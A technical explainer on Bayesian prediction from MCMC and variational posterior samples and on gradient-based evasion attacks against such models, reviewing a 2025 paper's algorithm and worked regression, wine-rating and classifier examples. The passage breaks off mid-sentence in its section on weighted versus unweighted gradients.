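# Evasion attacks on Bayesian models whose posterior is sampled by MCMC or variational inference

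## Bayesian prediction from samples, and evasion attacks

A Bayesian model uses a probability distribution over its parameters, whereas most other statistical models use a single fitted value for each. To predict the outcome for a new input, it averages the predictions from all parameter settings, weighting each setting by how plausible it is given the training data. The result includes a measure of uncertainty, which makes these models attractive in medicine, finance and other fields where confident mistakes can be harmful. Computing the average exactly is infeasible for most Bayesian models, so practitioners approximate it from a finite number of sampled parameter settings.

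An evasion attack misleads a model through a small, deliberate change to its input at prediction time, without altering the model or its training data. Most research on these attacks has concerned models with a single parameter setting. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) give a general method for attacking Bayesian models, in which the attacker uses the same kind of samples that the model's owner uses to predict. They present the attacks as diagnostic tools for finding a model's weak points before somebody exploits them.

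### Prior, posterior and prediction

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its outcome and $\theta$ for the full set of parameters. The *likelihood* $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ is the probability of the outcome $y$ for the input $x$ if the parameters were $\theta$. In linear regression it is a bell curve centred on a weighted sum of the inputs. In a neural network that sorts images into classes, $\theta$ holds the network's weights and biases, and the likelihood assigns a probability to each class. The *prior* $p(\theta)$ describes which parameter settings seem plausible before any data arrive. Given training data $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over the parameters after seeing the data:

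$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}, \qquad p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta .$$

The prediction for a new input is the *posterior predictive distribution*, or PPD, which averages the likelihood over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta .$$

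Suppose someone can draw parameter settings $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(S)}$ from the posterior. A plain average then stands in for the integral, as Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, write it for neural networks:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta^{(s)}) .$$

Each posterior draw is a complete parameter setting. For a Bayesian neural network (BNN), which has a posterior over its weights, each draw is therefore a complete network. Computing the average means running $S$ networks on the same input and averaging their output probabilities. If three draws give one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the PPD gives that class a probability of 0.6.

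Three draws that were all 0.6 would produce the same PPD for a different reason. When the draws differ across parameter settings, the uncertainty is *epistemic*, because the data have not established which setting is right, and more data could reduce it. When every draw is 0.6, the uncertainty is *aleatoric*, because the outcome itself is noisy under every setting. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that this split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model class and its features.

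### Why most models need samples

The obstacle is $p(\mathcal{D})$, the integral in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which runs over every parameter at once. One of the models that Arce and colleagues attack is a tiny network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. It has a single hidden layer of three neurons, with 40 weights and biases in total. A grid with ten values for each parameter would need $10^{40}$ evaluations. The integral cannot be solved algebraically either, because the network's output is non-linear in its weights.

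Linear regression with a *conjugate* prior, one that keeps the posterior in the same family of distributions as the prior, is the standard exception. Take outcomes $y = x^\top \beta + \text{noise}$, with a known noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a normal prior on the coefficients $\beta$ with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Lambda_0^{-1}$. If $X$ stacks the training inputs and $\mathbf{y}$ the training outcomes, the posterior is normal with

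$$\Lambda_n = \Lambda_0 + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top X, \qquad \mu_n = \Lambda_n^{-1}\left(\Lambda_0 \mu_0 + \tfrac{1}{\sigma^2} X^\top \mathbf{y}\right),$$

where $\mu_n$ is its mean and $\Lambda_n^{-1}$ its covariance. The PPD is normal too. It is centred on $x^\top \mu_n$, and its variance has two parts: an epistemic part, $x^\top \Lambda_n^{-1} x$, which depends on the input, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$, which is the same for every input. If the noise variance is unknown and has an inverse-gamma prior, the PPD becomes a Student's t distribution, still in closed form. Arce and colleagues use the linear model as a test bench, because exact gradients are available there to compare with the sampled ones.

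### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) produces posterior draws without computing $p(\mathcal{D})$. The basic scheme, Metropolis–Hastings, starts from some parameter setting, proposes a random move to another, and computes the ratio of the posterior density at the new setting to the density at the current one. Because $p(\mathcal{D})$ cancels in this ratio, the likelihood and the prior suffice. If the proposal is symmetric, the chain always accepts a move to higher density, and accepts a move to lower density with probability equal to the ratio. When it rejects a move, it stays at the current setting and counts it again. Successive draws are therefore correlated, but their distribution approaches the posterior as the chain runs.

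Blind random moves explore a high-dimensional space slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient of the log posterior to make long moves that still land on plausible parameter settings. Mukherjee and Vats (2026), in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, explain it with a ball in a frictionless bowl, where the height of the bowl is the negative log posterior, so plausible settings lie at the bottom. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its path and proposes its end point as the next sample. A computer can follow the path only in small discrete steps, usually with the "leapfrog" integrator, and this introduces an error in the ball's energy. An accept/reject test based on that error ensures that the samples follow the exact posterior in the long run. Hoffman and Gelman (2011), in *The No-U-Turn Sampler*, report that the computation needed for an independent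 draw from a $D$-dimensional target grows roughly as $D^{5/4}$, compared with $D^2$ for random-walk Metropolis.

HMC needs a step size and a number of steps, and the number of steps is hard to choose. If it is too small, the chain moves slowly, like a random walk, and if it is too large, the path returns to where it began. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), Hoffman and Gelman's extension of HMC, repeatedly doubles the length of the path, going forwards or backwards in time, until the path starts to turn back on itself. It then picks the next draw from the points it has visited. NUTS also tunes the step size automatically. Arce and colleagues use it to sample their wine-quality network.

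Every step of HMC in its full-batch form passes over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) avoids this. As Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proposed, it takes ordinary gradient steps on small random batches of data and adds noise of the right size:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \tfrac{\delta_t}{2}\, \widehat{\nabla} \log p(\theta_t \mid \mathcal{D}) + \sqrt{\delta_t}\, z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

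where $\widehat{\nabla}$ is the gradient estimate from the batch. The draws converge to the posterior if the step size $\delta_t$ shrinks towards zero. Many users keep it fixed, and then the chain settles on a distribution that differs from the posterior, partly through discretisation and partly through batch noise, as *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) explains. "MCMC draws" can therefore mean draws of quite different quality.

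The size of network these methods can handle depends on the variant. Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran full-batch HMC on modern architectures across hundreds of Google's TPU chips, and their samples have become a reference for judging methods that need less compute. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put the practical limit for HMC at a few hundred thousand parameters. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for sampling over its alternatives, collect results for other samplers on image classifiers with 11.2 million and 73 million parameters, and on 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in a language model. They report that sampling now takes about as long as the optimisation that finds a starting point. They also argue that a strict accept/reject correction is not worthwhile at this scale, so the speed comes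 partly from giving up the exactness that made HMC the reference.

### Variational inference

Variational inference (VI) turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation problem. The user picks a family of simple distributions $q(\theta)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}))$, which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising

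$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)),$$

an objective that rewards fit to the data and penalises distance from the prior, and from which $p(\mathcal{D})$ has again dropped out. Once the fit is done, draws from $q$ are independent and cheap, and they take the place of posterior draws in the average for the PPD. The price is an error that more draws cannot remove. Feng and colleagues note that VI is sure to reach the exact posterior only if the objective is convex in the variational parameters and the family contains the posterior, which is not the usual situation for a neural network.

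The choice of family determines which features of the posterior the approximation can keep. *Mean-field* VI, in the version known as Bayes by Backprop, gives each weight an independent normal distribution. This doubles the number of parameters to learn, since each weight needs a mean and a spread, and discards all correlation between weights. A *low-rank Gaussian* keeps some of the correlation by building the covariance matrix from a few shared directions plus independent variation for each weight. Arce and colleagues fit one to a classifier of handwritten digits.

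*Monte Carlo dropout* takes a network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and keeps dropout on at prediction time. Each random pattern of missing units counts as one draw from an approximate posterior. *Function-space* VI optimises over the functions the network computes, whereas the other methods optimise over its weights. Feng and colleagues treat it as the state of the art among approximate methods for BNNs and attack it alongside HMC, mean-field VI and dropout.

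### Evasion attacks and the perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could replace the input altogether, which would reveal little about the model. Researchers therefore set a *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ and allow only altered inputs $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$. These inputs form a ball around the original input $x$, and the shape of the ball depends on the norm. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, the attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most $\epsilon$.

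Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. On MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, Feng and colleagues allow an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean ($L_2$) length of $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$. Arce and colleagues report strong effects on the same kind of image with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, or about 0.018 per pixel if spread evenly. On the same pixel scale, this is a far tighter limit, even though 0.5 is larger than 0.3.

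Within the ball, the attacker searches for an input that raises some loss $L$, for instance the error of the predicted label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L\right).$$

The sign appears because, to a first approximation, the best use of an $L_\infty$ budget is to push every coordinate the full distance $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. FGSM is cheap, but it relies on the gradient at the starting point alone. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

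$$x'_{t+1} = \operatorname{Proj}\left(x'_t + \eta \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x'_t))\right),$$

with step size $\eta$. The *projection* step, $\operatorname{Proj}$, returns the nearest allowed input whenever a step has left the ball. For $L_\infty$ it clips each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and for $L_2$ it shortens the total change to length $\epsilon$. Feng and colleagues run 40 steps in their main experiments.

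The same method can serve other goals with a different loss. A *point attack* moves one expectation under the PPD, such as the mean prediction, towards a target value. A *distribution attack* moves the whole PPD towards a distribution the attacker chooses. Arce and colleagues use plain gradient steps for both, followed by the same projection. The new difficulty is that the gradient involves averages over the posterior, which the attacker can only estimate.

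### What the attacker has to know

Most of the experiments assume *white-box* access, in which the attacker knows everything about the model. Feng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the entire model and its parameters and can draw samples from its posterior. Arce and colleagues assume full knowledge of the model, its prior and its posterior. This assumption favors the attacker, but it is sensible for a stress test because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker is at less risk from a poorly informed one.

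Arce and colleagues also describe their attacks as "requiring only sampling access to the PPD". Taken literally, that phrase would cover someone who submits an input and sees random outcomes $y$ come back. Their algorithms ask for more. They draw parameter settings $\theta$ from the posterior, and they differentiate the likelihood $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ with respect to the input at each draw. A normal likelihood centred on a network's output $f_\theta(x)$ shows why the second ability matters:

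$$\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x, \theta) = \frac{y - f_\theta(x)}{\sigma^2}\, \nabla_x f_\theta(x) .$$

Someone with the sampled weights and the network's code can easily compute $f_\theta(x)$ and its gradient, since standard software differentiates the network automatically. Neither can be computed from a list of outcomes.

In this literature, sampling access means that the attacker can draw parameter settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and can evaluate the likelihood and differentiate it with respect to the input. The attacks carry over to models fitted by MCMC or VI because the attacker needs neither a formula for the posterior density nor the value of $p(\mathcal{D})$. An attacker who sees only sampled outcomes has weaker access and needs other methods.

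### Poisoning and "Bayesian adversaries"

*Poisoning* is an attack on the training data. In the PPD integral, it changes the data $\mathcal{D}$ in the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, so it can shift every later prediction and any conclusion that an analyst draws from the parameters. An evasion attack instead changes the input $x$ in the likelihood $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ and leaves the posterior alone, so it affects only the prediction for that input.

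Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, delete or duplicate a few observations to change chosen features of the posterior or a decision based on it. Their method also uses posterior samples, but it needs new ones as the altered data change the posterior, whereas an evasion attack leaves the posterior unchanged.

In *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "Bayesian adversary" to mean an attacker who samples a perturbation $\xi$ from the $\epsilon$-ball with density proportional to $\exp(\gamma L(x + \xi))$. PGD would instead search for the single worst perturbation. When $\gamma$ is near zero, the attack is close to uniform noise, and as $\gamma$ grows, it concentrates on the most damaging perturbations. The model under attack is not Bayesian, since it has a single parameter setting fitted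 by optimisation. They use the attack to train the model to be more robust.

A defender who does not know how an attacker might alter an input can also assign probabilities to the possible alterations. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes a Bayesian model that averages over these alterations as well as over the parameters.

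## Attacks that shift one predicted quantity

People who use a Bayesian model often act on a single number from its PPD, such as an expected price or the probability of a disease. A point attack tries to move that number to a value of the attacker's choosing. Arce and colleagues write the number as the expectation of some function $g$ of the input and the outcome:

$$\mu(x') = \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x', \mathcal{D}}\left[g(x', y)\right].$$

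The attacker picks a target $G^*$ and looks for the allowed input that brings $\mu$ closest to it:

$$\min_{x'} \; J(x') = \|\mu(x') - G^*\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon .$$

The choice of $g$ determines which number the attack moves. If $g = y$, the attack moves the mean prediction. If $g$ equals one when $y$ exceeds some threshold and zero otherwise, the attack moves the probability of exceeding the threshold. In classification, $g$ can be the one-hot vector for the outcome's class. Then $\mu$ lists the class probabilities, and a target with equal probabilities makes the model look as uncertain as possible.

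### The gradient as a product of two averages

When $g$ is a single number, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla J(x') = 2\,\bigl(\mu(x') - G^*\bigr)\,\nabla \mu(x'),$$

where every gradient is with respect to $x'$. The first factor is the signed distance that remains to the target. The second points in the direction in which the predicted quantity rises fastest. The attacker has to estimate both from samples.

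The first factor is easy to estimate: draw $\theta$ from the posterior, draw $y$ from the likelihood at $x'$, repeat, and average $g$. The second is harder because $x'$ also affects which outcomes are likely. Written out in full, the average is

$$\mu(x') = \int\!\!\int g(x', y)\, p(y \mid x', \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, dy\, d\theta .$$

The posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ does not depend on $x'$, so only $g$ and the likelihood need differentiating. The product rule yields $p\,\nabla g + g\,\nabla p$, and the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$ turns the second term into something that an attacker can average over samples:

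$$\nabla \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x', \theta}\left[\nabla g(x', y) + g(x', y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x', \theta)\right].$$

Substituting this into the chain rule gives Proposition 1 of Arce and colleagues. For each sampled outcome, the *score* $\nabla \log p$ is the direction in which to change the input to make that outcome more likely. Weighting the score by $g$ favours outcomes with high $g$.

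The derivation moves a derivative inside an integral, which is not always valid. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists sufficient conditions. In the notation used here, the likelihood must be continuously differentiable in $x'$, the product $g \cdot p$ must be integrable and differentiable, and the size of the gradient must stay below some fixed integrable function for every $x'$ considered. Arce and colleagues rely on the same kind of bound when they apply the dominated convergence theorem.

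These conditions usually hold in machine learning, but the estimate can be badly wrong where they fail. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a variable spread uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. Its mean is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$, but the score formula gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ because it omits the outcomes that become possible when the upper limit rises. The formula would fail in the same way for a regression model with uniform noise whose limits depended on the input, so an attacker using it could push the prediction in the wrong direction.

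### Algorithm 1

Arce and colleagues turn the proposition into a stochastic gradient method, their Algorithm 1:

1. Start at the original input, $x' = x$.
2. Draw $N$ parameter settings from the posterior and, for each, an outcome from the likelihood at the current $x'$. Average $g$ over them and subtract $G^*$. This estimates the first factor.
3. Draw $M$ new parameter settings and outcomes, and average $\nabla g + g\,\nabla \log p$ over them. This estimates the second factor.
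4. Multiply the two estimates, double the result, and take a small step in the opposite direction.
5. If the step has left the $\epsilon$-ball, project $x'$ back onto it. Return to step 2 until $x'$ settles.

Each step uses $N + M$ posterior draws. The outcomes must be new at every step because their distribution changes with $x'$.

A rough gradient estimate is enough if it is unbiased and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, because the noise then averages out over many steps. For linear regression with $g = y$, the objective $J$ is convex in $x'$ and the method converges toward the best possible attack. This is not guaranteed for a neural network. The gradient also vanishes wherever $\nabla \mu = 0$, so the search can stop far from the target.

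### Why the two factors need separate draws

It is tempting to save effort by using one batch of draws for both factors, but the gradient estimate is then wrong on average. Let $a_i$ be the value of $g$ at draw $i$, and $b_i$ the matching value of $\nabla g + g\,\nabla \log p$. If both factors use the same $N$ independent draws, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i - G^*\right)\left(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_j b_j\right)\right] = (\mu - G^*)\,\nabla\mu + \frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Cov}(a, b).$$

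The extra term comes from the pairs with $i = j$, where the same draw appears in both factors. It shrinks as $N$ grows, and it is zero with separate batches, even if each batch holds a single draw.

A small example shows how much damage the extra term can do. In a regression with one input, a known slope of 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a current mean prediction of 3, an outcome is $y = 3 + z$, where $z$ is standard normal. The score is $2z$, so for $g = y$ each draw contributes $b = 2z(3 + z) = 6z + 2z^2$. The average of $b$ is 2, the correct slope, but its covariance with $y$ is 6.

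Suppose the attacker wants to raise the prediction to 4. The true gradient is $2 \times (3 - 4) \times 2 = -4$, so the attacker should increase the input. Sharing the draws adds $2 \times 6/N = 12/N$ to the expected gradient. With one draw, the expected gradient is $+8$ and the attack moves in the wrong direction. With three draws, it is zero and the attack makes no progress on average.

The covariance equals twice the current mean, so it changes as the prediction changes. The expected gradient therefore reaches zero when the mean is $G^* \cdot N/(N+1)$. The attack settles around 3.64 with ten shared draws and around 3.96 with a hundred, and taking more steps cannot close the remaining gap to $G^*$.

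The simplest fix is to use separate batches. Another is to keep one batch but multiply $a_i$ by $b_j$ only for $i \ne j$, which removes the pairs that share a draw and still uses every draw in both factors.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this difficulty the *double sampling* problem. Many of their algorithms try to match the estimated value of a situation to an average over the situations that might follow. The gradient of the squared mismatch is also a product of two averages. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes the bias to replacing a product of expectations with the expectation of a product. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) notes that reusing one sample means optimising a different objective.

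This bias is harder to avoid in offline reinforcement learning than in an attack on a Bayesian model, where the attacker can draw as many parameter settings and outcomes as needed at the same $x'$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that two independent samples of the next situation would remove the bias, but recorded data never contain two for the same situation and action. More data of the same kind do not help.

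### Score-function and reparameterised gradients

Separate batches make the estimate correct on average, but it can still be very noisy. In the example above, $6z + 2z^2$ has a variance of $36 + 8 = 44$, so a single-draw estimate of the slope, whose true value is 2, has a standard deviation of about 6.6. Averaging 100 draws still leaves a standard deviation of about 0.66.

The noise has little to do with how hard the slope is to learn. For a slope $w$, a mean $\mu$ and a noise level $\sigma$, the standard deviation per draw is

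$$|w|\sqrt{\mu^2/\sigma^2 + 2}.$$

Adding 100 to every outcome would leave the slope unchanged but raise the example's standard deviation from 6.6 to about 206. A model with little noise in its outcomes is also harder to attack this way, because $\sigma$ is in the denominator.

Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from $g$ removes much of the noise. Because the score averages to zero, replacing $g$ with $g - \beta$ where it multiplies the score leaves the expected gradient unchanged for any constant $\beta$, as Mohamed and colleagues show. With $\beta = 3$ in the example, each draw contributes $2z^2$, and the standard deviation falls to about 2.8. The attacker needs no extra draws, because the estimate of $\mu$ from the first batch in Algorithm 1 can serve as the baseline. This introduces no bias because the first batch is independent of the second.

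*Reparameterisation* avoids the score altogether. A normal outcome can be written as $y = f_\theta(x') + \sigma z$, where $f_\theta(x')$ is the model's output and $z$ is noise that does not depend on the input. The attacker can then hold $z$ fixed and differentiate straight through $g$:

$$\nabla \mu(x') = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla g(x', y) + \frac{\partial g}{\partial y}\,\nabla f_\theta(x')\right],$$

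where $\nabla g$ covers only the direct dependence of $g$ on $x'$. In the example, with $g = y$, every draw gives exactly 2, and the noise is gone. If the slope is itself uncertain, each posterior draw gives its own slope. A posterior standard deviation of 0.1 for the slope then produces a standard deviation of 0.1 in the gradient, far below 6.6.

Separate draws still matter, because a parameter setting with a steep slope also tends to give a high or low prediction, but the bias is usually much smaller. At an input of 1.5, where a slope of 2 and no intercept give the mean of 3, the covariance is $1.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.015$, versus 6 for the score-function estimate.

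Reparameterisation requires the function $g$ to be differentiable in $y$. If an attacker wants to raise the probability that a wine scores above 7.5, $g$ jumps from zero to one at 7.5 and is flat everywhere else. Its derivative is therefore zero at almost every draw and gives the attacker no information. The score-function estimate works here because it uses only the value of $g$. Mohamed and colleagues also caution that when $g$ changes very sharply, reparameterised gradients can have higher variance than score-function gradients.

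In classification, the outcome is one of a few classes, so the attacker doesn't need to sample it. For each posterior draw, the attacker can sum $g$ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, and differentiate the sum. The only remaining randomness comes from the posterior draws.

Algorithm 1 uses the score-function form, which applies to both continuous and discrete outcomes. The regression experiments below have continuous outcomes and smooth functions $g$, so an attacker could get less noisy gradients by using reparameterisation instead.

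### The exact attack on linear regression

For linear regression with a conjugate prior, the attacker needs no sampling, because the mean prediction is $x^\top \mu_n$, where $\mu_n$ is the posterior mean of the coefficients. To reach a target $y^*$, the attacker has to change the prediction by $\alpha = y^* - x^\top \mu_n$. Shifting the input by $r$ changes the prediction by $\mu_n^\top r$, so whether the attacker can reach the target depends on how large $\mu_n^\top r$ can be when the length of $r$ is limited.

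Under the $L_2$ norm, the answer is $\epsilon \|\mu_n\|_2$, which the attacker achieves by moving parallel to $\mu_n$. If $|\alpha| \le \epsilon \|\mu_n\|_2$, the target is within reach and the smallest sufficient shift is

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\|\mu_n\|_2^2}\,\mu_n .$$

Otherwise, the attacker spends the whole budget in the same direction, or in the opposite one if the prediction has to fall.

Under the $L_\infty$ norm, every input with a non-zero coefficient should move in its useful direction, as in FGSM. The largest possible change in the prediction is $\epsilon \|\mu_n\|_1$, where $\|\mu_n\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. If the target is within reach, the shift is

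$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\|\mu_n\|_1}\,\operatorname{sign}(\mu_n),$$

and if not, each input moves by the full $\epsilon$.

If the coefficients have posterior mean $(-1, 2)$ and the attacker wants to raise a prediction from $-0.5$ to 3, then $\alpha = 3.5$. Under $L_2$, the coefficients have length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so the input shift is $(-0.7, 1.4)$, with length $3.5/2.24 \approx 1.57$. Under $L_\infty$, the absolute coefficients sum to 3, so the first input moves down and the second moves up, each by $3.5/3 \approx 1.17$.

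These formulas do not depend on the posterior covariance, so a non-Bayesian linear model with coefficients $\mu_n$, such as a ridge regression with a matching penalty, would be exactly as vulnerable. For this model and target, averaging over the posterior therefore adds no protection beyond any that comes from the prior's effect on the coefficients.

Arce and colleagues test Algorithm 1 on simulated data with two inputs. The sampled attack closely matches the exact one at every budget they try, and histograms of its gradient estimates centre on the true values. A one-step FGSM-style attack performs about as well for budgets up to 0.3.

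But the budgets in this experiment do not fit the formula. According to the paper's preprint, when the posterior mean is $(-1, 2)$, an $L_2$ change of about 0.3 is enough to move the prediction from $-0.5$ to 3. The paper's bound requires a change of 1.57. A change of 0.3 could raise the prediction by at most 0.67, to about 0.17.

The preprint also reports that a change of 0.2 is enough to reach 1.9. Both figures imply that the prediction rises by about 12 per unit of input change, but the coefficients allow at most 2.24. The similar ratio in both cases suggests that the experiment measured the budget on a different scale from the coefficients. A scaling error would not affect the comparison between the sampled and exact attacks, but 0.3 is not a reliable measure of how fragile the model is.

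### Three regression datasets

Arce and colleagues next attack linear models fitted to three public datasets. Wine Quality has 4,898 white wines with 11 chemical measurements each, and the outcome is a quality score. Energy Efficiency has 768 building designs with eight features each, and the outcome is the heating load. California Housing has 20,640 districts with eight features each, and the outcome is the median house value. For each dataset, the attacker tries to move the mean prediction to twice the average outcome in the training data.

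For each budget, the table gives the root mean squared error of the mean prediction on test data, measured first against the attacker's target and then against the true outcome. A successful attack reduces the first error.

| Dataset | Error measured against | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | attacker's target | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Wine | true outcome | 0.90 | 2.04 | 4.75 |
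| Energy | attacker's target | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |
| Energy | true outcome | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.90 |
| Housing | attacker's target | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |
| Housing | true outcome | 0.80 | 2.31 | 2.37 |

The results fit the closed-form attack, in which the prediction moves in proportion to the budget until it reaches the target. On the wine data, the distance to the target falls by about 9 per unit of budget, calculated from either the 0.2 or the 0.5 column. On the energy data it falls by about 5. On the housing data the rate is close to 10, but the target is much nearer, so a budget of about 0.24 should be enough to reach it. The attack stops once it reaches the target, which explains why the housing model's error against the true outcome hardly changes between budgets of 0.2 and 0.5.

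The differences between datasets therefore reflect the size of the coefficients and the distance to the target. Both depend on the units of the inputs and outcomes, so readers cannot use the table to rank the three models by robustness.

The wine target is also unrealistic. The average score is close to 6, so the attacker is aiming for about 12 on a scale that runs from 3 to 8. A linear model with normal noise has no upper limit on its predictions, so it will predict 10 if the inputs move far enough. A check that predictions stay within the scale would catch the strongest of these attacks.

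### The winery

The most detailed example concerns a winery that reports its wine's chemical measurements to a rating agency. The winery knows the true measurements $x$ but can declare slightly different ones, $x'$. Arce and colleagues define the value of a bottle as

$$g(x, y) = \exp(y^2/100) - c(x),$$

where $y$ is the quality score and $c(x)$ is the cost of production. The exponential makes each extra point of quality worth more than the last.

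The agency predicts quality with the three-neuron BNN described earlier, sampled with NUTS. The expected value of $g$ averages over the network's weights and the noise in the score, and it has no closed form. With unaltered measurements, the expected profit is about 1.4. The winery wants to raise it to 3, and Algorithm 1 reaches that target with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. The FGSM-style attack needs a larger budget and gives less stable results, as expected from a single step on a non-linear model.

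This experiment shows that the sampled attack works on a non-linear model with an MCMC posterior, where no exact solution is available. It is less convincing as an example of a plausible fraud. A wine with the top score of 8 would be worth $\exp(0.64) \approx 1.9$ before costs. For the expected profit to reach 3, the agency's model must predict a score above 10.

The same open-ended scale causes a technical problem. The average of $\exp(y^2/100)$ over normal noise is infinite if the noise variance is 50 or more. The gamma prior on the variance allows such values, so the posterior gives them a tiny probability. The exact expectation is therefore infinite, and Proposition 1 does not strictly apply. In practice, the data point to a variance below 1 and the sampler would never produce a value near 50, so the computed average looks normal. Limiting the outcome to the actual scale would solve both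 problems.

Arce and colleagues also compare two ways of limiting the winery's changes, both with a budget of 0.3. The attack changes all 11 measurements under the $L_2$ norm, but only six under the $L_1$ norm, which limits the sum of the absolute changes. Under $L_1$, the change to the eighth measurement accounts for 0.176 of the 0.3.

The linear model shows why the results differ. Under an $L_1$ budget, a change of a given size uses the same amount of the budget on any input, so the attacker should change only the input with the largest coefficient. For the posterior mean of $(-1, 2)$, this is the second input, which changes by 1.75. Under an $L_2$ budget, small changes use little of the budget because their squares are tiny, so it is better to spread the change over every input that has some effect. In a neural network, which input is most useful can change during the attack, and this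 may be why the $L_1$ attack on the wine alters several measurements.

The $L_2$ attack is stronger than the $L_1$ attack, even though both have a budget of 0.3. Its absolute changes add up to 0.77, more than two and a half times the $L_1$ attack's limit. Arce and colleagues conclude from the $L_1$ result that the measurements it changes are the ones most worth protecting, for instance by having the agency test them itself.

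Simple range checks might help as well. The original measurements all lie between 0 and 1, which suggests that Arce and colleagues rescaled each one to that range. As printed, the $L_2$ attack lowers the fourth measurement from 0.006 to $-0.127$, and the $L_1$ attack lowers it to $-0.075$. If 0 is the lowest value in the data, both attacks produce a measurement lower than that of any wine in the data. The budget limits the overall size of the change, but it does not ensure that the altered input describes a possible wine.

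## The gradient of the averaged prediction and the average of the gradients

An attacker who wants to move a class probability can average the draws' gradients, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Most attacks on classifiers instead raise the *log loss*, or cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. Because of the logarithm, averaging the draws' probabilities and then taking the log loss gives a different gradient from averaging the draws' log losses. The two gradients can point in opposite directions, and several experiments that found BNNs robust used the wrong one.

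### Weighted and unweighted gradients

Let $p_s$ be the probability that draw $s$ gives to the true class at input $x$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over $S$ draws. The model predicts with $\bar p$, so the attacker should lower $\log \bar p$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log \bar p = \frac{\sum_s \nabla p_s}{\sum_s p_s} = \sum_s \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\, \nabla \log p_s .$$

Averaging the draws' own log-probability gradients gives

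$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \nabla \log p_s = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s \frac{\nabla p_s}{p_s} .$$

Both formulas combine the same per-draw gradients. The gradient of the averaged prediction (below, the *weighted* gradient) weights each draw by the probability it gives to the true class, while the average of the gradients (the *unweighted* gradient) counts all draws equally.

Suppose two equally likely draws give the true class probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and these change with a single input at rates of 0.2 and $-0.1$. The averaged probability is 0.5 and its slope is 0.05, so the weighted gradient is $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$. The separate log-gradients are $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and $-0.1/0.2 = -0.5$, so the unweighted gradient is $-0.125$. An attacker using the weighted gradient lowers the input, and one using the unweighted gradient raises it. If the slopes stay constant, a step of one unit has these effects:

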